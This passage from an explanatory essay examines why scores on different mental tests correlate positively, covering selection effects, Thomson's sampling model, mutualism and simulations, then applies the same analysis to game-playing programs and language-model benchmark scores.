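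Selection can also create negative correlations. If a university admits students on their overall record, those with a weaker vocabulary tend to have other strengths, or they wouldn't have been admitted. Thurstone's 240 volunteers at the University of Chicago had been selected in roughly this way. The three best solvers in the 2025 SAT competition showed an extreme case of the same effect.

### Verbal and spatial ability after removing the general factor

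Even if verbal and spatial abilities aren't negatively correlated, they are less closely related than most. In *The structure of human intelligence*, Johnson and Bouchard (2005) compared three models of how abilities are organized, using 436 adults who had taken 42 tests. They favour a model with verbal, perceptual and image rotation abilities. Image rotation is the ability to picture how an object would look if turned, as people do with the hands and flags. In *Constructive replication of the visual–perceptual-image rotation model in Thurstone's (1941) battery* (2005), they then applied the model to the data on the 710 eighth-graders.

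Johnson and Bouchard later removed the general factor from people's scores. One of the main dimensions that remained had verbal ability at one end and image rotation at the other. The same contrast appears in the second directions of the student and Scottish tables, and in Smith's three pairs from 1938.

We would see such a dimension in either of the two populations described earlier. Removing the general factor, like subtracting each person's average score, can make even unrelated skills look negatively correlated. The dimension shows which abilities differ most from each other, but not whether there is a trade-off between them.

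Research on ability tilt has a similar problem. Tilt is the difference between a person's scores in two areas, such as mathematics and verbal reasoning, and it helps predict what people will do. In 2007, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 people who had scored very highly on the SAT, the American college admission test, by age 13. More than 25 years later, those with a mathematical tilt were more likely to have achievements in science and technology, and those with a verbal tilt in the humanities.

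This suggests that differences in emphasis, or in something like it, are real and long-lasting. But tilt is calculated by subtracting the verbal score from the mathematical score, so a mathematical tilt will be associated with lower verbal scores even if the two abilities help each other. If mathematical and verbal scores have equal variances and a correlation of r, the correlation between tilt and the verbal score is −√((1 − r)/2). With r = 0.5, it is −0.5.

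To show that people trade one ability for the other, researchers would need evidence from outside the table of scores. They could measure overall search power separately and compare people who have the same amount of it. Or they could give some people extra practice at one skill and see whether another skill develops more slowly in them than in people without the extra practice.

### Tests chosen because they correlate

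Negative correlations might also be rare because of how psychologists choose their tests. Smith notes that the makers of the SAT throw out questions that don't correlate well with the rest of the test. He also repeats the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that developers of later intelligence tests checked them against the early and influential Stanford–Binet and revised them until they agreed with it. Smith thinks this made the result inevitable in both of his 11-test tables.

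This kind of selection favours positive correlations but doesn't guarantee them. If two tests each have a correlation of c with an older test, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2c² − 1, which is −0.5 when c is 0.5. The two tests must be positively correlated only when c is above about 0.71.

Dropping tests that correlate weakly with the rest of a mixed battery can also fail to remove a trade-off. In one example from the model of program searchers, ten tests drew on two regions, with correlations of 1 within each group of five and −0.32 between the groups. Each test has a correlation of 0.45 with the total of the other nine, because four of them are in its own group. A developer who kept every test with a correlation above 0.4 would therefore keep all ten tests and all 25 negative pairs.

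Selection would distort the results more if the older test measured mostly one kind of ability, because tests of competing abilities would then be dropped. Thurstone's 1938 battery has this problem too, since he aimed to cover the tests then in use for measuring intelligence. Smith guesses that half of its 57 tests were already known to correlate with the general factor. That would leave about 390 pairs whose correlations weren't known in advance. If all 15 negative pairs are among them, they make up 4% of those pairs, compared with 1% of all pairs.

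The psychologist J. P. Guilford looked for mental tests that were uncorrelated. He classified mental abilities along three dimensions, with five, six and five categories, which gave 150 possible abilities. According to Smith, Guilford spent many years designing tests of these abilities and reported many correlations near zero. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of the general factor, replied that a paper by Alliger had refuted Guilford.

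Alliger objected that Guilford had tested mostly white male college students with a military connection. People in such a group differ less in general ability than the general population does, so correlations between their scores are lower. For example, suppose general ability accounts for 0.3 of the variance in each of two tests, so the tests have a correlation of 0.3. In a group with only a quarter as much variance in general ability, the correlation is 0.075/0.775, or about 0.10, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of 200 people.

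Smith accepts this point but not Alliger's remedy of multiplying Guilford's correlations by a correction factor. In the example, a factor of 3.1 would turn 0.10 back into about 0.3, but it would also turn a chance result of −0.05 into −0.15. If all the true correlations were zero, about half of the corrected ones would be positive and half negative. Most of Alliger's corrected correlations were positive, but many were negative. Smith points out that even if 70% were positive, up to 60% of the pairs could still be unrelated, because unrelated pairs could account for the 30% that were negative and an equal number of the positive ones.

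So Guilford may have been right about many of his pairs. Correlations of exactly zero would count against Smith's prediction that everything depends on one algorithm, but they wouldn't show a trade-off between abilities. A 1955 dataset of Guilford's, which Smith includes in his list, also has a strong leading direction. For its 364 people and 52 tests, the largest eigenvalue is about 9.8, compared with about 1.9 if the tests were all uncorrelated. It accounts for 19% of the variance, a much smaller share than in the Scottish table, partly because there are more tests.

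Having weighed all this, Smith estimates that between 0.1% and 5% of pairs are exceptions to the rule of positive correlations.

### Newer and broader samples

Recent studies agree with that estimate. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports on 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests. All 55 correlations were positive, and the analysis produced a single general factor. Tests of word knowledge, such as pronouncing words, were especially closely related to that factor. The result makes it less likely that the positive manifold is peculiar to the rich Western countries where psychologists have done most of their testing.

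Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task does it make you...*, used 62 tasks, more than the Thurstones had. Of the 1,891 correlations between pairs of tasks, 1,847 were positive and 44 were negative. The average was 0.41, close to the Scots' 0.42, and the leading direction accounted for 45% of the variance. Even the task least related to the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them.

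The 44 negative correlations were also weak, averaging −0.07. Chance could easily explain them, because each participant did only a few of the tasks, typically six or seven. Someone who does seven tasks contributes to 21 pairs, or about 1% of the total. If 3,000 people each did seven tasks, an average pair would have results from only about 33 of them, and the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.18. With errors that large, some true correlations of 0.2 would come out negative, and some slightly negative ones would come out positive. The study is therefore good evidence that abilities are positively correlated on average, but it couldn't detect a small number of weak trade-offs. To find those, researchers would have to give a few chosen pairs of tests to thousands of people.

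## Simulated minds that share no algorithm but show positive correlations

Several simple models of minds with no shared algorithm easily produce positive correlations between mental abilities. Smith counted the same pattern in people as evidence that they share one universal algorithm, but that inference is sound only if minds without a shared algorithm would be unlikely to produce the pattern.

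### Thomson's dice

If only a general factor connects the tests, the correlation between any two tests is the product of two numbers, one for each test, so the columns of the correlation table are proportional to one another. Spearman took a close match to this pattern as proof of a general factor.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced the same pattern with dice. He made up ten "tests", each the total shown by a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. Each roll of all the dice gave the marks of one imaginary boy.

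Two of these tests correlate because they share dice. Every die contributes the same amount of variance, and only the shared ones contribute covariance, so

correlation = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test).

For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common. Their correlation is 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24.

Thomson compared these correlations with those from a second set of ten tests, in which 19 dice counted towards every test and so acted as a general factor. The two sets of correlations differed by 0.016 on average. He estimated that telling them apart would take more than a thousand subjects, far more than most researchers had tested.

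He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for a class of 36 boys. Five of the 45 correlations came out slightly negative by chance, although all the true values were positive. Spearman's formula for detecting a general factor should give a value near 1 when such a factor exists, and it gave 1.04.

Thomson concluded only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish general ability from overlapping smaller factors, not that general ability was a fiction. He admitted that he hadn't arranged the dice at random, but a random arrangement produces positive correlations too.

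### Tests that sample from many small elements

Suppose a mind consists of N independent elements, and the quality of each one varies between people with a variance of 1. Test i draws on a random fraction p_i of them, and the score is their sum, which has variance p_i × N. Two tests share p_i × p_j × N elements on average, and this is also their covariance. The expected correlation is therefore about

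(p_i × p_j × N) / √(p_i × N × p_j × N) = √(p_i × p_j).

Two tests that each use 400 of 1,000 elements share about 160. Their correlation is 160/400 = 0.4, close to the average of 0.42 in the Scottish table. If the second test used only 100 elements, the two tests would share about 40, and their correlation would be 0.2. With ten tests that each use 400 elements, the leading direction accounts for 46% of the variance.

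The general factor in this model is a person's total over all the elements. A test that uses a fraction p of the elements has a correlation of √p with that total, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with the total. A general factor would produce exactly this pattern, but here the total is only a sum that a researcher could calculate. The elements need not involve learning, and no algorithm has to perform all the tasks.

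*Measuring mental capacity* describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a way that might distinguish them without using correlations. If a single general factor determined people's expected scores on ten tests, those scores would all lie on one line in ten-dimensional space. In the sampling model, with more elements than tests, they could lie anywhere in that space. This is only an idea, and random error would scatter the observed scores around the line.

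Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, notes that Thomson never claimed the mind physically works this way, and argues that his model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. That is fair as far as the correlations go, but Smith's inference is about what causes them, and Thomson's model produces them from many small causes rather than a single one.

*A dynamical model of general intelligence* summarizes more specific objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, although we would expect a narrow test to use few elements. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need mostly the same elements, but they are only modestly correlated. Some apparently unrelated tasks are highly correlated. These objections depend on guesses about which elements a test uses, and nobody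 knows how to count those elements.

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, in which some elements are used much more widely than others. Nearly every test needs a few executive processes, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as skills specific to its subject. A weak executive process is a bottleneck, because someone who loses track of half the problems can solve at most half of them, however good their vocabulary or spatial skills are.

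### Abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they measure some of the same things. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a model in which the abilities themselves start out unrelated and become correlated during development. They called it mutualism, after the relationship between species that benefit each other, and adapted its equation from ecology:

dx_i/dt = a_i × x_i × (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i × (x_i/K_i) × (sum of M_ij × x_j over all other abilities j).

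Here x_i is the current level of ability i, and a_i is how fast it grows. K_i is the limit it would reach by itself, which might depend on the size of some part of the brain. M_ij is how much ability j supports ability i. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn use short-term memory more efficiently.

An ability stops growing when

x_i = K_i + (sum of M_ij × x_j).

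Its final level is therefore its own limit plus the support it gets from the others. The growth speeds and starting levels affect only how it reaches that level.

Suppose there are two abilities that support each other with strength m. Solving the two equations gives

x_1 = (K_1 + m × K_2)/(1 − m²),

and the same for x_2 with the limits exchanged. With m = 0.3, someone whose limits are both 3 reaches a level of 4.29 in both abilities. Someone whose first limit is 4 reaches 5.38 in the first ability and 4.62 in the second, so a higher limit for one ability raises both.

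If the two limits vary independently and have the same variance, the correlation between the abilities is

2m/(1 + m²).

For m = 0.3, this is 0.6/1.09 = 0.55. If the abilities compete, so that m = −0.3, the correlation is −0.55. The influence can also differ between the two directions. If the first ability supports the second with strength 0.4, while the second holds back the first with strength 0.1, the correlation is still positive, at 0.28.

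Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on the abilities were all independent, and every ability supported every other with a strength of 0.05. The correlations were close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted them well. Two abilities linked this weakly would have a correlation of only 0.10 alone. With 16, each ability also supports the others indirectly, by supporting abilities that support them. *A complex network framework to model cognition* (Rosell-Tarragó, Cozzo and Díaz-Guilera, 2018) gives a formula for the average final level of the abilities in such a network. If all the limits are 3, the average level is 12, so three quarters of each ability comes from the support of the others.

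The effects of competition don't build up in this way. If the 16 abilities held one another back with a strength of 0.05, the equilibrium equation would give correlations of only about −0.05. A rise in one ability directly lowers the others, but those others then hold one another back less.

In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues removed all the links and instead gave the limits a correlation of 0.5, as a common biological cause might. The results were nearly the same as with mutual support. But people with high scores would all do well for the same reason if there were a common cause, whereas with mutual support one person may do well because of an exceptionally high limit for memory and another because of one for language.

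Some of the links can also be harmful. When the researchers drew the strengths at random around an average of 0.05, so that about 19% were negative, the correlations varied more but their average stayed roughly the same. They also tried four groups of four abilities, with strengths of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. By the equilibrium equation, these strengths give correlations of about 0.25 within groups and 0.13 between them. The simulation produced a general factor and four smaller ones, much like the factors psychologists find in real test batteries. Rosell-Tarragó and colleagues report that a positive manifold is possible with any network of links, but that the shape of the network affects how many factors appear.

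### One general factor against eight independent ones

McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, compared simulated populations in which people had either one underlying ability or eight independent ones. Each population had 2,000 people, who took ten tests. A test score was the sum of the person's abilities, each multiplied by a weight for that test, plus luck.

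McFarland set each weight by adding a random number with a standard deviation of 1 to a fixed number, called the bias. He varied the bias to change how consistent the weights were, and rescaled them so that a larger bias wouldn't simply make them all larger. With a bias of 0, an ability hurts performance on about as many tests as it helps. With a large bias, it affects nearly all tests in the same direction. An ability that lowers every score produces positive correlations just as well as one that raises every score.

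For each bias, he generated 100 correlation tables with one ability and 100 with eight. The second column below follows from the normal distribution, and the others give McFarland's results:

| Bias | Weights with the unusual sign | Average correlation, one ability | Average correlation, eight abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 27% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 | 12% | 0.27 | 0.43 |
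| 1.8 | 4% | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Some of these averages don't match the formulas McFarland gives. One ability with a bias of 1.8 should produce an average correlation of about 0.39, not 0.66, and eight abilities should produce about 0.24, 0.54 and 0.70 for the three larger biases. But the averages also rise with consistency under the formulas.

A single general ability isn't enough to make the correlations positive. With a bias of 0, the correlations from one ability typically ranged from −0.72 to 0.73 within a table. At a bias of 1.2, the smallest correlation in a table was −0.23 on average with one ability, but +0.08 with eight. If the only ability hurts performance on one test, that test correlates negatively with all the tests the ability helps. With eight abilities, the other seven can compensate.

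Factor analysis didn't recover the eight abilities either. McFarland chose the number of factors with a common rule, which counts the eigenvalues greater than 1. At the largest bias, the rule gave only one factor in 90 of the 100 tables, and it didn't give all eight at any bias.

We can express the condition for positive correlations more generally. Suppose many independent influences affect test scores, and the effect of each one varies across tests with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Without luck, the average correlation between tests is about

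μ²/(μ² + σ²).

If the effects are normally distributed and their mean μ equals their standard deviation σ, each influence lowers scores on about 16% of the tests, but the average correlation is still 0.5. Harris's inequality rules out negative correlations when independent influences never lower scores, but positive correlations are common even when the influences sometimes do.

This works because different influences harm different tests. A search emphasis that favours verbal tests over spatial ones doesn't meet the condition, because its average effect is near zero.

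### Physical fitness and common circumstances

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, so a battery of athletic tests would also have a general factor. We don't infer from this that the body can do any physical task, or that running and throwing use the same mechanism. A healthy heart helps in most sports and seldom hurts, whereas a heavy build helps a shot-putter but slows down a marathon runner.

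Some influences that make scores correlate aren't abilities. Smith points out that pupils who often miss school will do worse in both French and algebra, whatever their talents. Good schools may have better teachers in every subject. Spearman got his pupils' grades in all subjects from the same schoolmaster, who could have favoured those he liked. People may also think less well after a meal, which would lower all the scores of those who ate before a test session.

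These effects would have to be large to produce strong correlations. Smith supposes that a meal might matter at least as much as certain temporary effects that others have put at 3 to 9 IQ points. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. If half the test-takers had just eaten, and this cost them 9 points on every test, it would contribute a variance of 4.5² = 20.25 and produce a correlation of only 0.09. For schools to produce the Scots' average correlation of 0.42 by themselves, half the population would have to attend schools that raised every score by about 19 points compared with the other half's schools.

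So Smith is probably right to doubt that any one circumstance explains the positive manifold. But many small ones could add up, like the elements in Thomson's model. Ten independent circumstances that each contributed 4% of the variance of every score would produce a correlation of 0.4 between any two scores. Researchers can remove some of them by using several graders who don't know the pupils, comparing pupils with similar attendance, or spreading the tests over several days.

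### Telling the explanations apart

One way to distinguish these explanations is to improve a single ability and see whether others improve. If a common cause produces the correlations and training affects only the skill specific to one test, no other score should change. In Thomson's model, training that improved all of a test's elements equally would also raise scores on other tests, by about 40% as much if each test uses 40% of the elements.

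In the mutualism model with 16 abilities, training that raises one ability's limit improves each of the other abilities by only about a sixth as much as the trained one, even though the correlations are around 0.5. A study that found little transfer would therefore be weak evidence against mutualism. Training that raised an ability's current level but not its limit would have no lasting effect, even on the trained ability, because the final levels don't depend on earlier ones.

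It would also be hard to know which ability to train. In two of van der Maas's simulations, the same ability was most closely related to the general factor. It strongly influenced all the other abilities in the first simulation, but was strongly influenced by them in the second. Training it would therefore help the other abilities much more in the first. Transfer wouldn't rule out a universal learner either, since a learner that reuses parts of old solutions should also show transfer between related tasks.

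Mutualism can also be tested against data on child development. In a study Nancy Bayley published in 1949, children's test results in their first three years had essentially no correlation with their results at 18. The correlation rose during childhood and was quite high between 11 and 18. Mutualism predicts this pattern because the starting levels of abilities in the model don't affect their final levels. But tests for babies necessarily measure different things from tests for adults, which could also explain the low early correlation.

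Some evidence counts against mutualism. Smith cites newer studies that measured how quickly seven-month-olds got used to something and how much they preferred new things. These measures correlated at about 0.4 with IQ measured 4 to 18 years later. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* says that a correlation between infant performance and adult intelligence would be a problem for mutualism. The problem is less serious if the infant measures reflect some of the limits. In the simulation with 16 abilities, each limit correlates at 0.25 with a person's average final level.

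A better test would follow the same children over several years. If abilities help one another, children with larger vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning than children with the same reasoning score but smaller vocabularies, and vice versa. A common cause that affects both skills at different ages could still produce this pattern, so experiments would be more convincing.

Brain damage can impair one ability and leave others intact. Jensen and Eysenck considered this a problem for Thomson's model, under which they expected damage to affect many tests at once. That would be true if the damage destroyed elements at random, but a local injury could have a narrow effect if neighbouring elements served similar tasks. Even in Thomson's dice experiment, removing any one die would affect at most five of the ten tests.

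Van der Maas and colleagues reply that abilities may depend on one another only while they develop, so an adult could lose one without losing the others. This is plausible, but their equation doesn't include it. If the links between abilities are fixed, lowering the limit of one ability eventually lowers every ability it supports, so their reply requires the links to weaken with age.

If people work like Smith's universal learner, damage to the search should stop them from learning new tasks but leave intact the programs they have already found. The case of Henry Molaison fits the second part of this prediction. In 1953, a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards Molaison could barely learn new facts or remember new events, yet his measured IQ was 112, slightly higher than before. But the psychologist Brenda Milner found that over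 three days he became much better at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. This suggests that people learn facts and movements by at least partly separate mechanisms. Smith could reply that Molaison had lost a store of memories that the search uses for some tasks, rather than the search itself.

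## Game-playing programs and language models

If a shared algorithm makes abilities correlate, the correlations should be weaker among programs that use different algorithms than among programs that all learned in the same way. Game-playing programs and language models allow a rough test of this. The entrants in one game competition used many unrelated methods, whereas nearly all language models are large neural networks that learned by predicting the next word in huge collections of text. The correlations are much weaker among the game-playing programs, but the two groups also differ in ways unrelated to sharing an algorithm.

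### Programs built on different algorithms

The General Video Game AI competition tests programs on games that are new to them. Each program gets a description of the game's current state and a simulator in which it can try out actions before choosing one, but it doesn't get the rules in advance. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) analysed the results of 23 programs from the 2015 competition. Some searched through sequences of moves in a fixed order, some used random trial runs to find promising moves, some improved their plans by a process modelled on evolution, and one moved at random.

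Each program played 49 games with five levels each, and attempted every level five times. Hernández-Orallo treated the levels as 245 separate tasks and scored each program by the share of attempts it won. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.106, and 17,464 of the 29,890 pairs (58%) had a positive correlation.

We can't tell from these results how many pairs of games really trade off. With only 23 programs, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.2, so even if every true correlation were 0.106, about 31% would come out negative. Very hard levels would add more negative correlations. If two levels each have only one winner, and the winners are different programs, the correlation between the levels is −0.05, although winning on one doesn't make it any harder to win on the other. On some levels no program won at all, so Hernández-Orallo added a tiny random number to every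 score to make the correlations calculable. Any correlation that involves one of those levels is pure noise.

The results show that the general factor is weak at best. A single factor accounted for 22% of the variance, compared with about 8% expected by chance if the tasks were unrelated. But weighting all 245 levels equally would account for only 11%, because the mean correlation between levels is 0.106 and (1 + 244 × 0.106) / 245 ≈ 0.11. The factor must therefore weight the levels very unevenly, and it probably measures skill at some of the games more than skill at games in general. Hernández-Orallo concludes that even the best programs in the competition were not really general game players.

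### A positive manifold from a shared goal

His second population was 400 short programs that he generated at random. Each program operated in a ring of 21 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule set each cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Each of the 256 possible rules of this kind served as a task. A program could read the cells on either side of it, move, and change the cell it was on. It received a higher reward when there were more 1s nearby.

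These programs couldn't learn, and they shared no method beyond the simple language they were written in. Yet 91% of the correlations between tasks were positive, with an average of 0.125. Hernández-Orallo suspected this was because all the tasks rewarded the same thing. A program that kept writing 1s would do fairly well under most rules, and one that kept writing 0s would do badly.

To test this, he reversed the reward on half of the tasks so that programs now had to surround themselves with 0s. He also let them see whether their last reward had been above a certain level, because otherwise every program would have the same average score, as in the No Free Lunch results. The average correlation in a new population of 256 random programs was 0.004, so the manifold had come from the tasks and not from anything the programs had in common.

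Tests for language models could have a similar effect. Many of them consist of multiple-choice questions in written English, so a model that handles that format well has an advantage on all of those tests.

### Do abler populations have a weaker general factor?

Spearman found that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a group of people with low ability but only 0.47 in a group with normal ability. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Spearman compared it with economics, where each additional unit of one input eventually adds less to production. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel later suggested that a deficit in some central process limits everything a person does, while people without such a deficit can be better at some skills than others.

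Jensen's simpler explanation was that the abler groups varied less in ability. As with Guilford's students, a narrower range of ability lowers the correlations. Halving the standard deviation of general ability would lower a correlation of 0.78 to 0.47, so the narrower range could account for all of Spearman's difference. The tests may also have been too easy for the abler group. When Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov gave abler people harder problems in 1995, that group had the higher correlations.

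Hernández-Orallo looked for the same law among the game-playing programs. He ranked the 23 programs by average score and compared groups with adjacent ranks, such as the 11 weakest and the 11 strongest. The correlations showed no clear trend with ability. They mostly rose with the spread of overall performance within a group, as Jensen's explanation predicts.

He then tried to match the difficulty of the tasks to the ability of the programs. The level numbers were useless as a measure of difficulty, since their correlation with the average score was −0.03. He used the programs' failure rate instead, and compared weak programs on easy levels with strong programs on hard ones. Correlations now rose slightly with ability, but the trend was clear for only two of the six group sizes he tried. For the five best programs on the 53 hardest levels, the average correlation was 0.13.

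From this he suggested that AI may follow the opposite law, in which more capable populations have stronger positive correlations as long as the tasks are hard enough for them. He admitted that his two experiments were not enough to establish this.

### How general is one agent?

A population's general factor doesn't measure how general any of its members is. In *I.G.*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) describes two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on all of them, while the other scores 1 on four and 0 on the fifth. The first seems more general, but a high average or a high score on the general factor doesn't distinguish them.

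The variance of an agent's scores isn't a good measure either, because most agents do worse on harder tasks. Hernández-Orallo therefore takes difficulty into account. Let A(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent performs acceptably. Its capability C is the area under the curve of A(h), and M is the area under the curve of h × A(h). He defines

spread = √(2M − C²), and generality = 1/spread.

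Suppose one agent does every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond that. Its capability C is 10, M is 50 and its spread is 0, so its generality is infinite. Another agent does half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 20. Its C is also 10, but M is 100, so its spread is 10 and its generality is 0.1.

He uses this definition to answer an old objection to general intelligence, that an agent with limited resources has to favour some tasks over others and so can't be good at everything. Such an agent can still be good at everything up to a certain difficulty, so by this definition even a weak agent can be completely general. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) likewise separates capability from generality and defines both without reference to a population.

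If every agent in a population is perfectly general in this sense, a more capable agent can do every task that a less capable one can. Success on each task then depends only on capability, and by Chebyshev's inequality no correlation between tasks can be negative. But if all the agents have the same capability, there are no correlations, even though each agent is perfectly general.

A strong general factor can also occur among agents that are far from general. If every agent scores exactly half as much on image tasks as on word tasks, the correlation between the two is 1, although each agent has the same large gap in its abilities. Whether Hernández-Orallo's measure detects this gap depends on how we determine the difficulty of each task. If we estimate difficulty from the same agents' scores, image tasks will count as harder and the measure will miss the gap. In his study of random programs,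 he avoided this by defining a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest program that performed it acceptably.

### Hundreds of models, one method

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests, including mathematics, history, medical knowledge and common sense. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.42 among the Scots who took the Wechsler tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

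Part of the difference comes from the tests. Tiredness and bad days can affect human scores, while half of the tests for the models had 300 or more questions, so luck hardly affected the scores. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range and included nothing spatial. Three tests of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were practically the same test. The lowest correlation was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, so low correlations in this table probably don't indicate competing abilities.

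Many of the models were modified copies of one another, since anyone can download an existing model and train it a little further. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates partly by comparing their names. Samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave results similar to those from the sample of 591. But models with quite different names can still descend from the same original, so the sample contains fewer than 591 independent models. Chance would typically move a correlation near zero by 0.04 among 591 independent models, but by 0.23 if they amounted to only 20 independent families. The average correlation of 0.73 would still be far above zero, but small differences between correlations could easily be due to chance.

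Mixing small and large models is a more serious problem, since models that vary widely in size are bound to vary widely in overall ability. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, which isn't enough to explain the manifold by itself. If two tests correlate at 0.73 because of a single general factor, and size affects them only through that factor, they would still correlate at about 0.66 among models of equal size.

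Size is only one factor in a model's overall ability. Two models with the same number of parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text, and the quality of that text also matters, so comparing models of equal size does not remove these differences.

### The rise and fall of the leading direction

Newer models are usually better than older ones at everything, which also produces positive correlations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for those of the same kind. But some of the benchmarks covered models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

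In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to separate this effect from the rest. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because old models predate the newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting results on the older ones. Every correlation he had enough data to calculate was positive.

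His main analysis covered 19 models that each had scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science). The leading direction accounted for 90% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87 between benchmarks.

Krakauer then fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The correlations between these distances show whether a model that scores better than expected for its release date on one benchmark also does so on the others. All ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the leading direction still accounted for 77% of the variance. So steady progress over time explains some, but not most, of the general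 factor among these models.

He also analysed each period of development separately, both with all five benchmarks and with four of them, leaving out GPQA Diamond. The table gives the share of variance in the leading direction:

| Release dates | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
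| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | |

The title refers to this rise and fall, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 all developers relied on larger networks and more text, so every ability rose together. Their methods then diverged. Some built networks that use different parts for different inputs, some added special training in programming, and some trained models to reason at length before answering. He also suggests that models began to use tools such as code interpreters for routine work.

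When he instead pooled all the models released up to each date, the share for four benchmarks hardly fell, from a peak of 95.5% in early 2024 to 93.3% at the end. The weak early models stayed in the sample and kept the range of ability wide, which hid the decline.

But the decline is hard to interpret even within periods. The last figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm a second factor from so few. The fall from 92% to 77% is between two groups of seven models. For a single pair of benchmarks, a drop in the correlation from 0.90 to 0.71 could easily occur by chance in samples that small.

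We would also expect this fall if the later models were closer together in overall ability. The calculation is the same as for Spearman's two groups. If the spread of general ability was about half as large in the later period, and nothing else changed, the share would fall from 92% to about 77%. Krakauer argues that the fall must reflect a real divergence between models, because a period of a few months leaves little room for a trend over time. This answers the objection about dates, but it doesn't rule out a narrower range of ability as the cause.

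Ceiling effects could also have lowered the correlations, even without any specialisation. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, relating general capability to expected score. Near the top of such a curve, even a large difference in capability changes the score very little, so luck and faulty questions have more influence on the ranking.

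The explanation based on tools is the weakest. As Krakauer notes, the benchmarks were designed for models without tools, so they don't directly measure what a model does with tools. His other evidence is that adding one model, DeepSeek V3, to the sample turned the leading direction by 6.4 degrees. That turn is small, and the old and new weights would rank models in almost the same way.

### Trade-offs that appear after subtraction

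Krakauer also claims that once he removes the general factor, progress on one benchmark trades off against progress on others. After he subtracted the leading direction from the scores of the 19 models, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that direction, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score, which makes the average correlation close to −1/4 whether or not there is any trade-off.

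The individual pairs are more informative than the average. After the subtraction, competition mathematics and PhD-level science still had a correlation of +0.59, and grade-school mathematics and programming had a correlation of +0.53. The most negative correlation, −0.80, was between grade-school mathematics and PhD-level science. But this pair was positively correlated in the original scores, and its correlation was still +0.47 when Krakauer removed only the trend over time. Models that were better than their contemporaries at PhD-level science also tended to be better at grade-school mathematics.

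This pattern separates two easier benchmarks from two harder ones, so score ceilings could also produce it. Suppose three models differ only in general capability. They score 20, 90 and 95 on an easy test, which mainly separates the weakest model from the other two, and 10, 20 and 70 on a hard test, which mainly separates the strongest. The correlation between the tests is 0.67 instead of 1. Among many such tests, the easy ones would correlate more closely with each other than with the hard ones, and subtracting the leading direction would make easy and hard tests look opposed even without a second ability.

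### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second direction that is harder to explain by difficulty. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. The leading direction accounted for about half the variance, and all the weights Epoch lists for it are positive.

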